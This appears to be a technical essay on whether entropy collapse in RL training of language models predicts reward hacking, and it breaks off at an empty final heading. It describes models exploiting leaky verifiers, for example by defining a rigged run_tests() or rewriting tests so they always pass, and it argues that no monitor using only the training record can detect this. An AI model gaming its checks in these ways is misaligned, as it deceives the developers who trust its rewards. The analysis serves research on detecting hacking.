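# Policy entropy collapse and reward hacking: early warning or ordinary convergence?

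## What policy entropy and exploit lock-in are, and what prediction would require

Policy entropy measures how random a language model's choice of words is. Engineers log it when they train a model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the well-rewarded responses more probable. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. Its entropy usually falls during training. Entropy collapse means any fall to a very low level, whatever the cause.

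Engineers who watch training runs will eventually see reward climb while entropy drops. This can happen because the model has learned the task and stopped writing answers that fail, or because it has found a way to collect the reward without doing the task and settled on that. Entropy is an appealing way to tell the two apart because it is easy to log. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook on this kind of training, computes it in two lines of code and rates it the most useful diagnostic in the field. But Verma uses it mainly to spot runs that have stopped learning, which is a different problem from detecting a model that cheats.

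### How the reward reaches the model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier checks each answer and returns the reward. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known solution. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Under a common scheme in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Some projects instead use a second language model as the verifier.

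Much of the work on entropy uses one training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, and the verifier gives each a reward r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every response by comparing it with its own group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes a response's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less so. Suppose the group has sixteen responses and the verifier accepts four. Each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one of the sixteen, that one gets about +3.87. The formula therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, however the response earned its reward.

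In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a coding environment with an exploitable reward and trained small Qwen3 models in it on LeetCode problems. The prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will evaluate the solution, but does not show its code. If a response defines its own run_tests(), the environment will run it. The reward is 0.5 points for code that compiles, plus 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own version. A wrong program can therefore earn the full 3.5 points, the same as a correct one, if the response includes a run_tests() that checks nothing.

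### Token entropy and sequence entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position t it assigns a probability π(a) to every token a in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The entropy of that distribution is

H_t = − Σ π(a) ln π(a)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Take a flat distribution in which four tokens have probability 0.25 each: the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Now take a peaked one, with 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others. The favourite contributes 0.030 and the other three 0.138 together, for a total of about 0.17 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is 4 in the flat case and about 1.2 in the peaked one.

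Training software usually logs token entropy, the average of H_t over the tokens of sampled responses. It tends to be small even before a collapse because most tokens are highly predictable from the preceding text. For example, a search agent that Verma trained began at 0.188 nats.

Implementations also differ in how they average entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each response and then across responses, while the code in Verma's handbook averages over all positions in the batch, which gives long responses more weight. For one response of 100 tokens at 0.5 nats and another of 900 tokens at 0.1, the first method gives 0.30 nats and the second 0.14. A change in response length can therefore move the logged curve even if the model's certainty at each position stays the same.

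Sequence entropy is a different quantity, although the literature often calls both "policy entropy". It is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses to one prompt:

H(Y | x) = − Σ π(y | x) ln π(y | x)

where y runs over all possible responses to the prompt x. It equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, with no division by length, and that can make a large practical difference. Suppose a model picks one of four solution methods with its first token, each with equal probability, and then writes 99 further tokens with no uncertainty at all. The sequence entropy is 1.39 nats but the token entropy is only 0.014. If training wipes out three of the four methods, the logged curve drops by 0.014 nats, which nobody would notice. If training merely makes the model more regular in its punctuation and stock phrases, the curve may drop by several times as much.

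*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) splits sequence entropy exactly into three parts: uncertainty about whether the verifier will accept the response, variety among accepted responses, and variety among rejected ones, with the last two weighted by how often each outcome occurs. A fall in any of these can lower the total, so the drop may mean that the model makes fewer errors or that it has lost good strategies. The split does not separate reward hacking from legitimate success, because the verifier accepts responses that exploit a loophole. Variety among accepted responses falls both when a model abandons several legitimate methods for a single exploit and when it settles on a single legitimate method.

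### Exploits, hacking onset and lock-in

An exploit is a kind of response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines p as the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q as the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Training pushes p up, but q is not part of the objective. Reward hacking is training in which measured reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. For example, if p rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and q rises from 0.05 to 0.8, the reward more than doubles, but the probability of a correct answer, p(1 − q), falls from 0.38 to 0.18. A few exploits are not enough to meet this definition, because a model can learn them and still improve at the intended task.

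Studies differ somewhat in what they count as a hack. Deng and colleagues include responses that solve the problem but also contain a rigged test function, because the tampering shows intent. Their hacking rates therefore cover slightly more than exploits.

Hacking onset is the training step at which exploits pass a stated share of sampled responses. Deng and colleagues set that share at one half. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models trained against language-model judges, instead defines onset as a rise of at least five percentage points above the starting level at two consecutive evaluations, ten steps apart. It measures from the starting level so that the judge's initial errors are not counted as hacking. Suppose exploits rise from zero to 5% of responses by step 50 and to 50% by step 90, and entropy drops sharply at step 70. The drop comes 20 steps before onset under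 the one-half rule, but 20 steps after it under the five-point rule.

Onset also varies between repeats of the same training recipe. Deng and colleagues made ten runs for each of eight recipes and used the median onset of five runs to forecast the median of the other five; the forecast was off by about 24% on average. An entropy drop in one run and an onset in another are therefore very weak evidence of which comes first, and both have to be measured in the same run.

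Exploit lock-in is the state in which nearly all sampled responses use the exploit and too few alternatives appear for training to reverse it. Training stalls because the advantage formula gives every response in a group an advantage of zero when they all get the same reward. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, such a group contributes no gradient, apart from any penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Verma describes how falling entropy leads to the same stall, because as the distribution narrows, the responses in a group grow more alike and earn the same reward.

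Closing the loophole after lock-in may not help much, which is why an earlier warning would be useful. Suppose the model uses the exploit in 99.9% of its responses and writes an honest, correct solution in the remaining 0.1%. If an engineer then repairs the verifier so that the exploit earns zero, only about 1.6% of groups of sixteen responses will contain an honest solution. In every other group, all the responses fail, so the model has nothing to learn from. If the exploit rate were 90% instead, with honest solutions making up the rest, more than 80% of groups would contain one.

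High rates of hacking do not always amount to lock-in. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, a solution and a test, and let them edit both. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which had earlier learned from examples that included a little cheating, ended up rewriting the test so that it always passed in 96% of responses when it always took its most probable next token. The rate was 85% when it sampled at random from its distribution, as models do during GRPO training. At 85%, a group of sixteen responses would still contain, on average, two or three that did not rewrite the test this way. Whether those are enough to move the model away from hacking depends on whether any of them are correct.

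### Three claims about the fall

Entropy falls in many runs with no apparent loophole. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many algorithms in this family reduce entropy as a natural part of training. A fall alone therefore cannot be the warning, and anyone who proposes entropy as an alarm has to make a more specific claim. There are three candidates for that claim, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

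One claim is that entropy falls further or more abruptly in a hacking run than in a sound one. *Long-MDR* (2026), which reports on training a research agent over long chains of tool use, makes a similar distinction between healthy convergence and collapse. It diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. That rule is sensible for finding agents that have stopped exploring too soon, but it could mislead if applied to hacking, because a model that has just found an exploit shows falling entropy and rising reward, which looks like healthy convergence under this rule.

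The timing claim is that entropy drops before exploits take over, so the drop could be used to predict them. Even a signal that separates hacking runs from sound ones very well may fail to predict hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tracks a score that measures how little reasoning a model needs to obtain its reward. In a GRPO run with a loophole, the score rose sharply once the model began to exploit it, while in the run without one it stayed flat or fell. The score is useful for detecting exploitation, but it did not rise beforehand.

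The third candidate is where entropy falls. An average over thousands of responses could hide a fall concentrated on the prompts where the exploit works, or in the responses that use it. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics and measured its entropy on the text of prompts. Entropy fell on prompts from inside and outside the training domain, and fell more on those inside. Ordinary learning thus produces an uneven fall as well, so a monitor would need a pattern that doesn't also appear in ordinary learning.

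### What it takes to predict

A fall in entropy predicts hacking only if it is more common before exploitation than in sound runs and comes early enough for someone to act on it. The first condition is easy to overlook if one examines only runs that went wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 training runs, 10 lock onto an exploit. Entropy falls sharply beforehand in all 10, but it also falls sharply in 80 of the 90 sound runs.

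| Invented example | Sharp fall | No sharp fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that lock onto an exploit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sound runs | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| All runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |

An alarm that goes off at every sharp fall in entropy catches all 10 hacking runs, but it also goes off in 80 healthy runs, which the engineer then has to investigate. The engineer learns almost nothing from the alarm, because it raises the probability that a run will lock onto an exploit only from 10% to 10/90, or about 11%.

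How much an alarm raises the odds of hacking depends on the ratio of the alarm rate in hacking runs to the rate in sound runs. Here the rates are 100% and 89%, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 1.125. If only 9 of the 90 sound runs had shown a sharp fall, the ratio would be 10 and an alarm would raise the probability of hacking from 10% to 53%, enough to justify stopping a run and reading its responses. Every hacking run in the table had a sharp fall, so in this example a run without one is certainly sound. Entropy would therefore be some use for ruling out hacking, even though it is nearly useless for detecting it. That holds only if hacking never occurs without a sharp fall, which is a strong assumption.

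How early a warning must come depends on what the engineer can do in response. *Long-MDR* dealt with a collapsed agent by restoring a saved checkpoint and resuming training with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. The equivalent for a hacking run would be to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread and repair the verifier. The engineer would have to discard more training if the alarm came late.

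Entropy tends to fall during training anyway, so a low value just before reward hacking begins proves little. A run without hacking might well have reached the same value at the same step. The fairest comparison is between two training runs that are identical except that one verifier has a loophole. If their entropy curves separate before exploits become common, and do so repeatedly across several random seeds, the fall gives some warning. If they separate only afterwards, entropy can at best detect hacking that is already common, and if they never separate, it does not detect hacking either.

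## Theory: why reinforcing any reward lowers entropy, and when

The entropy curves of a hacking run and a sound run will separate only if something in training treats an exploit differently from a correct answer. The standard explanation of why entropy falls gives no reason to expect this. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents that explanation, building on an earlier proof by Jiacai Liu to work out how one training update changes entropy.

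### The covariance formula

Take a single position in the text. The model computes a score z(a), called a logit, for every token a, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Raising one logit makes that token more probable and every other token slightly less so. Differentiating the entropy H of this distribution with respect to one logit gives

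∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) [ln π(a) + H]

The average of ln π(a) under the model's own distribution is −H, so the bracket is a token's log-probability minus that average. It is positive for likely tokens, so raising their logits lowers entropy, and negative for unlikely tokens, so raising their logits spreads probability out and increases entropy.

A training update changes all the logits at once, each by some small amount Δz(a). Adding up the effects, and ignoring terms that shrink with the square of the step size, gives

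ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) [ln π(a) + H] Δz(a) = −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a))

The covariance is over tokens drawn from π. Entropy therefore falls when the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already probable.

The change in the logits depends on the algorithm. Suppose the advantages A(a) average to zero under the policy, as they do when a baseline equal to the mean reward is subtracted. With a learning rate η, the plain policy gradient gives Δz(a) = η π(a) A(a), and a variant known as the natural policy gradient gives Δz(a) = η A(a). Substituting these yields

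ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, πA) for the plain policy gradient

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, A) for the natural policy gradient

*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the plain-gradient result by the same steps. The algebra also holds when a whole response is treated as one action, which is how Cui and colleagues tested it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the verifier accepts only the more likely one. The mean reward is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8 (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The covariance in the natural-gradient formula is 0.16 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2), or about 0.22, so a step with η = 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.022 nats. If the verifier accepts only the less likely response, the covariance becomes negative and entropy rises by about the same amount.

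This calculation does not depend on why the verifier accepted a response. The reward enters through A, which is the same for a correct proof and an exploit with the same score in the same group. Entropy therefore still falls by 0.022 nats if the 0.8 response is an exploit.

In practice the covariance is usually positive. Cui and colleagues tracked it while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that it stayed above zero throughout, was largest early on, and followed a similar curve to the rate of entropy loss. It was higher on easy prompts, where the model's most probable answers tend to be right, than on hard ones. By the same logic, an exploit that is already probable under the model should make entropy fall on a hard prompt as it would on an easy one, although they did not test this.

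The derivation assumes that each context has its own independent logits, but in a real network all contexts share weights. Tests disagree on how well the result holds despite this. Yu and colleagues computed the covariance over the full vocabulary between neighbouring checkpoints, and it predicted the direction of the entropy change in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs. That is less impressive if entropy nearly always fell, because always guessing "down" would also score well. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the covariance estimate with the true entropy change during GRPO training of three models and found correlations between roughly zero and 0.05. They attribute these low correlations to an assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own estimator, which works position by position, reached about 0.4.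 The covariance formula therefore predicts the direction of entropy change fairly well, but the batch version predicts its size poorly.

### Which token updates raise entropy

Hao and colleagues' estimator also shows what each sampled token contributes. Apart from positive weights, the contribution is

−A π(1 − π)(ln π + H)

and it is zero for any token whose update the algorithm has cut off. Two signs decide the direction: whether the advantage is positive, and whether the token is likely or unlikely. That gives four cases.

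| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls: a favourite gets stronger | Entropy rises: a rare choice gains ground |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises: a favourite loses ground | Entropy falls: a rare choice gets rarer |

*BAPO* (2025) counts a token as likely when its probability is above the exponential of the average log-probability, which equals exp(−H) when the average is over the model's own distribution. This threshold is 0.25 for four equally probable tokens. It is about 0.84 for a peaked distribution with 0.17 nats of entropy, so only a dominant token counts as likely there. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) instead uses fixed cut-offs, above 0.7 for high probability and at most 0.3 for low, and finds the same pattern of rises and falls in entropy.

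All four kinds of update happen at once, and the logged entropy curve shows their combined effect. A model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so rewarding its responses mostly makes those tokens even more likely, which lowers entropy. When Hao and colleagues trained only on responses with positive advantages, entropy collapsed quickly, and when they trained only on those with negative advantages, it stayed high.

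Rewarding a rare exploit raises entropy while the exploit's distinctive tokens are unlikely, then lowers it once they become likely. Rewarding a rare correct method has the same effect, so neither the rise nor the fall identifies an exploit.

### Clipping lowers entropy even under random rewards

Entropy depends on clipping as well as on the reward. Clipping is a safeguard that GRPO inherits from an older algorithm, PPO. It uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the response was sampled. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε, where ε is typically 0.2.

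Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of the two clipping limits. The upper limit mainly blocks unlikely tokens from gaining probability, which lowers entropy compared with an unclipped update. The lower limit stops some tokens from losing more probability, which raises entropy. To check this in a real network, they copied the full state of a Qwen2.5-3B run and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper limit had the larger effect, lowering entropy by about 0.0016, while the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005.

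The effect is easiest to see when the reward is a coin flip. The advantage is then unrelated to the response, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. Yet with random rewards and standard clipping, Park and colleagues saw entropy fall in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, but entropy rose when they turned clipping off.

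Chen and colleagues explain the rise with a term that the first-order formula omits and that grows with the square of the step size. In a choice between two options, this term lowers entropy on average if the more likely option has less than 82.4% of the probability and raises it if that option has more. Language models are usually far above that threshold. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, the top token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

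True rewards have their own effect on entropy. In Park and colleagues' experiments with no upper clipping limit and a lower limit of 0.2, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under true ones, though the two runs used models of different sizes. Still, a model can lose entropy while learning neither the task nor an exploit. A comparison between a sound verifier and an exploitable one has to hold the clipping settings fixed, or the difference between the entropy curves may come from clipping rather than the loophole.

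### A fitted law linking accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues are best known for an empirical curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on held-out test problems, H is token entropy on the training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, under the law accuracy rises linearly as that number falls towards one. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. With invented constants a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, a fall in entropy from 0.5 nats to zero would raise accuracy from 31% to 50%, and further training would not raise it any more.

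They fitted the curve to 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math). The models were trained on mathematics and code without any term to keep entropy from falling. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 data points. For Qwen2.5-7B, different training algorithms produced the same curve. When they fitted the curve to only the first 36 steps of Qwen2.5 runs, it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code.

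Averaged over the 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The paper that proposed this theory thus found a steep early drop in entropy during ordinary training, on tasks chosen because a program could check them and reward hacking was unlikely.

Cui and colleagues did not think the law was universal, and pointed to other projects where entropy behaved differently with different starting models or with training data from outside the model. Their own interventions also broke the link between entropy and performance: across the settings they tried, they saw no relationship between the entropy they imposed and performance. A tiny group of tokens dominates the covariance, with the top 0.02% averaging 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Restraining the updates of 0.01% to 0.1% of tokens was enough to change the whole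 entropy curve. One of their two methods, KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO at the point where GRPO levelled off, and also improved accuracy.

Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of clipping limits and found no clear trend between entropy and average accuracy. But the runs with higher entropy tended to solve a wider range of problems, as measured by pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. In a separate comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper clipping limit raised pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%.

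Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives at two model sizes, with one run for each. The objectives' ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training and still scored 61% and 71% on a standard mathematics test.

Accuracy can also rise with almost no loss of entropy. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models by adding random noise to the weights, scoring the altered copies and moving towards the better ones. On a held-out science test, token entropy dropped substantially under GRPO but stayed largely stable under this method. The method also improved single-attempt accuracy, though on average by less than GRPO did. Losing entropy as accuracy rises therefore seems to be a feature of a family of algorithms rather than of learning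 from rewards in general.

Keeping entropy up does not guarantee good performance either. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), several methods that held entropy at moderate levels performed much worse than the paper's own method, which shapes how entropy changes over time. Verma's handbook, *What Broke & Why*, describes a run whose entropy stayed healthy while its accuracy zigzagged, though it still recommends using one's own logs to fit the relation between entropy and performance.

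A more basic problem with using the law to detect exploits is that R is true accuracy, and reward hacking means that reward and true accuracy diverge. The covariance formula predicts that entropy can fall as the reward rises, whatever happens to R. An engineer could fit the curve early in a run and check whether accuracy later drops below it, but this requires measuring accuracy on held-out problems with a trustworthy verifier, and that measurement would reveal the hacking on its own.

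### One prompt with ten possible answers

A small invented example shows how little the size of the fall has to do with cheating. Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, each treated as a single action. Four are correct, with probability 0.05 each. One is an exploit, also at 0.05. The other five are wrong, with probability 0.15 each. The entropy is

5 × 0.05 × ln(1/0.05) + 5 × 0.15 × ln(1/0.15) ≈ 2.17 nats

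A sound verifier accepts the four correct answers, and a leaky one accepts the exploit too.

| Where training ends | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sound verifier, all four correct answers equally likely | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Leaky verifier, all five accepted answers equally likely | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| Either verifier, one correct answer only | 0 |
| Leaky verifier, the exploit only | 0 |
| Leaky verifier, the exploit in 20 equally likely wordings | ln 20 = 3.00 |

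If training only removes the rejected answers, the leaky run loses less entropy than the sound one (0.56 nats against 0.79) because one more answer, the exploit, remains. The leaky run is also not yet reward hacking, because although the exploit makes up a fifth of its responses, the chance of a correct answer has risen from 20% to 80%.

A run that settles on a single answer ends with zero entropy. Under the plain policy gradient, this can happen even when all the accepted answers earn the same reward. Some are sampled more often than others by chance, and because the logit update is Δz(a) = η π(a) A(a), an answer that becomes more probable also gets larger updates from then on. Entropy ends at zero whether the remaining answer is correct or is the exploit, though in the second case the probability of a correct answer also falls to zero.

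In the last row, the exploit still starts with a total probability of 0.05, but this is split evenly among 20 wordings. The split raises the initial entropy by 0.05 × ln 20, to 2.32 nats. Training on the exploit alone then raises entropy to 3.00. An exploit could plausibly behave this way. In Deng and colleagues' coding environment, for example, the program around a rigged test function can be almost anything that compiles. Once every response in a group uses the exploit, training stalls, so nothing concentrates probability on fewer wordings.

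Entropy also rises before it falls towards these final values. Initially exp(−H) is about 0.11, so all the accepted answers count as unlikely and the ordinary wrong answers as likely. Rewarding the accepted answers and penalizing the wrong ones therefore raises entropy. Under the natural gradient with the leaky verifier, entropy climbs from 2.17 nats to a peak of 2.30, where accepted and rejected answers have equal shares, and then falls towards 1.61. With the sound verifier it peaks at about 2.27. The 0.03-nat difference between the peaks would be hard to see on a logged curve.

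### When the fall comes

The timing can be worked out in a similar way. Suppose a share q of responses to a prompt uses the exploit and the rest are honest attempts, right or wrong. The entropy over complete responses then splits exactly, by the same rule that lets one split it by verifier outcome:

H = h(q) + (1 − q) H_honest + q H_exploit

H_honest is the entropy among honest responses, and H_exploit is the entropy among exploits. The first term, h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), is the uncertainty about which kind of response the model will write. It is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.69 nats, when q is 0.5.

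Take H_honest = 2 and H_exploit = 0.2, two more invented values, and let the exploit spread while both stay fixed.

| Share of responses using the exploit | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 5% | 2.11 |
| 14% | 2.15 |
| 50% | 1.79 |
| 75% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.27 |

Entropy rises at first because the exploit adds variety before it displaces the old responses. It peaks when the exploit's share of responses, q, satisfies ln((1 − q)/q) = H_honest − H_exploit. If that gap is 1.8 nats, the peak is at q = 0.14, and entropy does not return to its starting value until q is about 0.36. At q = 0.5, entropy is only 0.21 nats below its starting value, out of an eventual drop of 1.8. If the log-odds of the exploit grow at a steady rate, entropy falls fastest at about q = 0.69, so the sharp drop would confirm that the exploit had taken over but would come too late to predict it.

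The early rise in entropy is also a poor warning sign, because learning a new correct method would produce it too. Entropy even rises in runs where nobody planted a loophole. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with a raised upper clipping limit, and entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80 while accuracy improved quickly. Responses with negative advantages caused most of the rise in entropy.

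The pattern in the table depends on several conditions. If the exploit is common from the start, entropy does not rise. At an initial share of 30%, entropy begins at 2.07 nats and falls from the first update, reaching 1.79 when the share reaches one half. An engineer who defines onset as a share of one half would therefore see entropy fall before onset. H_honest may also shrink while the exploit spreads, because the model is getting better at the task or repeating itself more. Entropy could then fall early for a reason unrelated to the exploit.

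The size of the gap also matters, because entropy peaks at ln(1 + e^(−gap)) above its starting value. That is 0.15 nats for a gap of 1.8 but less than 0.0001 for a gap of 10. Values like 2 and 0.2 make sense for the entropy over distinct answers or methods, but the entropy over full texts is much higher: a 400-token response averaging 0.2 nats per token has 80 nats. If the exploit has only 5, the rise is negligible and entropy falls almost linearly as q grows. A 5% share of exploits then produces about 5% of the total fall, so the drop happens alongside the exploit's growth rather than before it.

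Training software, however, usually logs token entropy, and there the length of the exploit can change the order of events. Yu and colleagues point out that when one splits a token average by outcome, no separate term for uncertainty about the outcome appears. The choice between honest work and the exploit still adds some entropy at the tokens where the model makes it, but at most 0.69 nats per response, which all but disappears in an average over hundreds of tokens. What remains is a weighted mean of two levels. If the software averages over all positions in a batch, longer responses carry more weight, and the curve has completed half its fall when

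q = L_honest / (L_honest + L_exploit)

where the two L's are the average lengths. Suppose honest responses have 400 tokens at 0.2 nats and exploits have 0.05 nats per token. If an exploit takes 100 tokens, the halfway point comes only when 80% of responses use it. If it takes 1,600 tokens, for instance because the model pads it with repetitive text, the halfway point comes at 20%. In that case the logged curve would have dropped from 0.2 to 0.125 nats well before exploits made up half of all responses, and would give some warning under the one-half rule. Under a rule that sets onset at a rise of five percentage points, the same drop would still come too late.

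## Theory: what a training record can reveal about hacking

The examples so far assumed that an exploit spreads. Moya and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does and prove a limit on what anyone can learn about it from the data that training produces. The limit applies to every entropy statistic, but it is narrower than it first looks.

### When the exploit share grows

They sort responses into correct ones (G), exploits (H, for "hack") and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. The verifier accepts everything in G and H, so the acceptance probability p equals p_G + p_H. The exploit share of accepted responses, q, equals p_H / p.

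To keep the mathematics manageable, they treat training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises p fastest. The average reward, which equals p, can then never fall. The probability of a correct response, p_G = p(1 − q), changes at the rate

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt

Here (1 − q) dp/dt is the gain from rising acceptance, and p dq/dt is the loss as accepted responses shift towards exploits. Reward hacking begins when the loss exceeds the gain.

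Whether q grows depends on how an update for one group affects the others. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the three groups' log-probabilities, that is, the directions in weight space that raise each group's log-probability fastest. The log-odds of an exploit against a correct response, z = ln(p_H / p_G), then change at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ]

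and q grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the term q |s_H − s_G|², which is never negative, the hack bias. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows.

They call (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. For example, suppose rejected responses usually lack a properly formatted final answer, correct ones usually have one, and exploits always do. An update that teaches the model to format its answers then helps exploits most. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, q shrinks.

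In the simplest case, a prompt has one response of each kind, each with its own logit. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so exploits gain on correct responses only if q is above one half, meaning that exploits are already more common. Real networks share weights between responses, so the outcome can also depend on the rejected responses. Moya and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. Acceptance began at two thirds and the exploit share at 0.3, which made the initial hack bias 1.2. Keeping the reward and the initial exploit share fixed, they changed only the features of the rejected responses to set the initial leakage at +1, −1 or −3. At +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. At −1 it rose for longer before falling, and at −3 it kept rising.

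A loophole therefore doesn't guarantee that exploits will spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small code models from three families against leaky unit tests. The share of programs that passed these tests but failed a stricter suite stayed flat in two families and declined in the third.

It also matters that the verifier makes the same mistake every time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a verifier that errs at random. If it accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, wrong responses earn less on average and die out, and the errors mainly slow learning. An exploit in Moya and colleagues' model earns the full reward every time, as a correct response does, so the reward does not favour correct responses over it.

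### The same record for a sound run and a hacked one

Moya and colleagues then ask what a monitor could learn from the training record. They define the record as the prompts, the sampled responses, the verifier's decisions, the model's weights, probabilities and gradients, and anything one can compute from these. This includes token entropy, sequence entropy, the entropy on any single prompt and the covariance that predicts the direction of entropy change, which all follow from the model's probabilities. The record excludes only information about correctness from outside the verifier.

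Their Proposition 4.1 states that the training record has the same probability distribution whether every response the verifier accepts is correct or some accepted responses are exploits that the model has a positive chance of writing. A monitor that uses only the record therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

In one task from their own experiments, the correct answer is a string of twelve digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Two teams could train the same model on this task with the same prompts, verifier and random seed, where one team needs only the last two digits and the other needs all twelve. The model would learn to get the last two digits right but not the other ten. That would be a success for the first team and reward hacking for the second, even though their entropy curves would be identical at every step.

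The proof is by induction. Both runs start from the same weights. Suppose their records agree up to some step. The training procedure depends only on the record and on random draws, which are the same in both runs. It therefore picks the same prompt and samples the same response, the verifier returns the same reward, and the weights receive the same update. The records then agree after that step too, and by induction after every later step. The argument does not require gradient flow, so it applies to GRPO with clipping as well as to the idealized model. Logging for longer or adding randomness to the monitor does not change the result.

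An alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often in both cases. The ratio of alarm rates, calculated as in the invented table of 100 runs, is exactly 1, so an alarm does not change the odds of hacking.

Two further propositions extend the result. The first is that even an engineer who knows that some accepted responses are exploits cannot determine from the record which ones they are. Swapping the labels of all accepted responses, so that the correct ones become exploits and the exploits become correct, leaves the record unchanged, so any guess about a particular response is wrong under one of the two labellings. The second is that no update is guaranteed to cure hacking, because an update that makes exploits rarer under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the other. Moya and colleagues work this out for three training penalties, including the usual penalty for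 drifting away from a reference model. They do not discuss entropy bonuses, but the argument applies to those as well, since such a bonus depends only on the model's probabilities. These measures may still help on a given task, but they are not guaranteed to.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues anticipated this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They proved that no agent can be sure of doing well if nothing limits how the reward it observes may differ from the true one. Their example is a robot that observes a high reward while standing in the shower. That reward may be faulty, in which case the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes. But the reward for baking cakes could equally be the faulty one.

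### How far the limit reaches

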